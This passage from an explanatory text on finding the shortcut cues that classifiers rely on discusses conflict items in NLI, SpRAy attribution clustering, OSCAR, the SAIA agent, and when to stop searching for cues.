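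A successful baseline shows only that a cue exists. Xu and Gao's untuned language-model judges, for example, ignored a cue that would have given them nearly every answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested on SNLI whether models rely on such cues, using conflict items. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one she was riding it through the Sahara.

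A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs in five of the six groups. In the sixth, where the answer changed from "undecided" to "true", it did so for only 42%. The average is about 73%, well above guessing but well below the model's 91% on ordinary pairs. So the model clearly used the premise, but the title's "they don't" is too strong. Some of the gap may come from the rewritten pairs being harder rather than from the hypothesis cue.

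### Finding candidates in the model's behaviour

Attribution maps can suggest candidate cues that nobody would have thought to look for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, the map-grouping method mentioned earlier, because looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow.

They applied it to an older, pre-neural image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps for horses formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

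The clusters alone would not have proved that the classifier relied on the tag, because maps often highlight conspicuous features that a network ignores. Editing the pictures gave better evidence. Removing the tag from horse photographs greatly weakened the "horse" score, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari with a tag is a conflict item, which the researchers could make only once they knew about the tag.

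SpRAy also found a cue that manual inspection of the maps had missed. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue because the planes were photographed against the sky. Changing how the padding was filled in strongly affected the network's output. Clustering works best for cues like these, which can be located in the picture and affect a recognisable group of pictures.

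A tester may suspect that a classifier relies on a broad property, such as a person's sex, but not know which visible feature carries it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR for this situation, a method that compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected property.

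1. The program draws an attribution map for each model on every test image and divides it into regions, such as the squares of a grid.
2. It ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes the median rank of each region over all images.
3. It calculates how closely the tested model's ranking matches that of the property predictor, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain.

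One test used a hair-colour classifier trained on 10,000 photographs. In 9,950 of them, the blond people were women and the others were men. The correlation from the third step was 0.96, and it fell as the researchers added more blond men and dark-haired women to the training set. The regions that contributed most were in the lower part of the face. This helps the tester, since a chin or a beard is easier to edit than "gender".

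OSCAR needs labels for the suspected property, so it can narrow down a cue but cannot discover one that nobody has named. It also needs images that line up, and its evidence is a correlation between maps. The researchers also intervened, giving less weight to the suspicious regions inside the network and more to the others. For the hair-colour ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of hair and gender from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21% on average. The intervention made little difference on chest X-rays, where the signs of a person's sex seem to be spread over the whole image.

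When a model receives both an image and a text, it helps to know which to search first for the cue. Hasić and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray that their classifier labelled as a collapsed lung, although the written report ruled one out. Their method assigned 87% of the attribution to the image, which is not suspicious by itself because an X-ray may legitimately outweigh a report. They also found that removing a tube from the image changed the diagnosis, which makes the tube a candidate for a proper conflict test.

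### Propose, test, revise

Whatever the source of a candidate, the next steps are much the same:

1. Check whether the candidate could have helped in training, by measuring how often it matched the label. If the training data are not available, skip this step.
2. Build items on which it conflicts with the cue that currently explains the answers best, and keep the other listed cues fixed or balanced.
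3. Run a single-cue control for the candidate.
4. If the answers follow the candidate, add it to the list and cross it with the others. If the old cue no longer has any effect, its earlier score came from the candidate.
5. Repeat the within-cell check with the new list.

For the striped and dotted drawings, the first round would replace texture with average brightness. But if all the objects were the same size, average brightness would rise and fall with the total amount of white in the picture. A second round could compare a small object with a brightness of 60 to one three times as large with a brightness of 20. Both contain the same amount of white, so a network that gives them different answers cannot be using that total alone.

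*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that automates a loop of this kind. SAIA uses a language model to propose a cue and to generate or edit images that test it. It then makes new images with and without the cue. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close together, SAIA revises its explanation and starts another round, up to a limit of ten, though it usually stopped after two to four. In one case, its first explanation was that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores to educational settings, but it then found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear.

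The team tested SAIA on classifiers with planted preferences. Five required two properties at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both properties in four of them. For another five, either property was enough, and SAIA found both in only one of them. The researchers think SAIA stopped too early, because one correct property was enough to separate the two sets of images.

The within-cell check could help here, because the "low" set of non-wooden benches would include some on a beach, which would still score high, and wood cannot explain those scores. Another remedy is to hold the first cue constant and search again, much as Scimeca and colleagues removed the dominant cue to see which came next. Neither remedy addresses the language model's prior associations. SAIA did worse when the planted preference went against common associations, and the researchers suspect confirmation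 bias.

### When to stop

How long to keep looking for cues depends on the purpose. A hospital that only needs to know whether a metal token changes the diagnosis can stop after testing the token, even if the detector has other shortcuts. Someone who wants to explain the detector's answers in general needs a list of cues that predicts them. They can reasonably stop when the list predicts the answers to new items, including combinations of cues not used to build the list, and the variation left within cells is no larger than noise or too small to matter. The case for stopping is stronger if the last few candidate cues came from different sources and none of them changed the answers.

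The list may still be incomplete. A random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of missing a cue that occurs in 1% of images, so rare shortcuts can easily be left out. The test also can't distinguish between cues that no item has separated, such as texture and brightness in the first set of drawings. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use, because anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. The safest conclusion from a conflict test is therefore that the model follows texture, or something that accompanied texture in these images.
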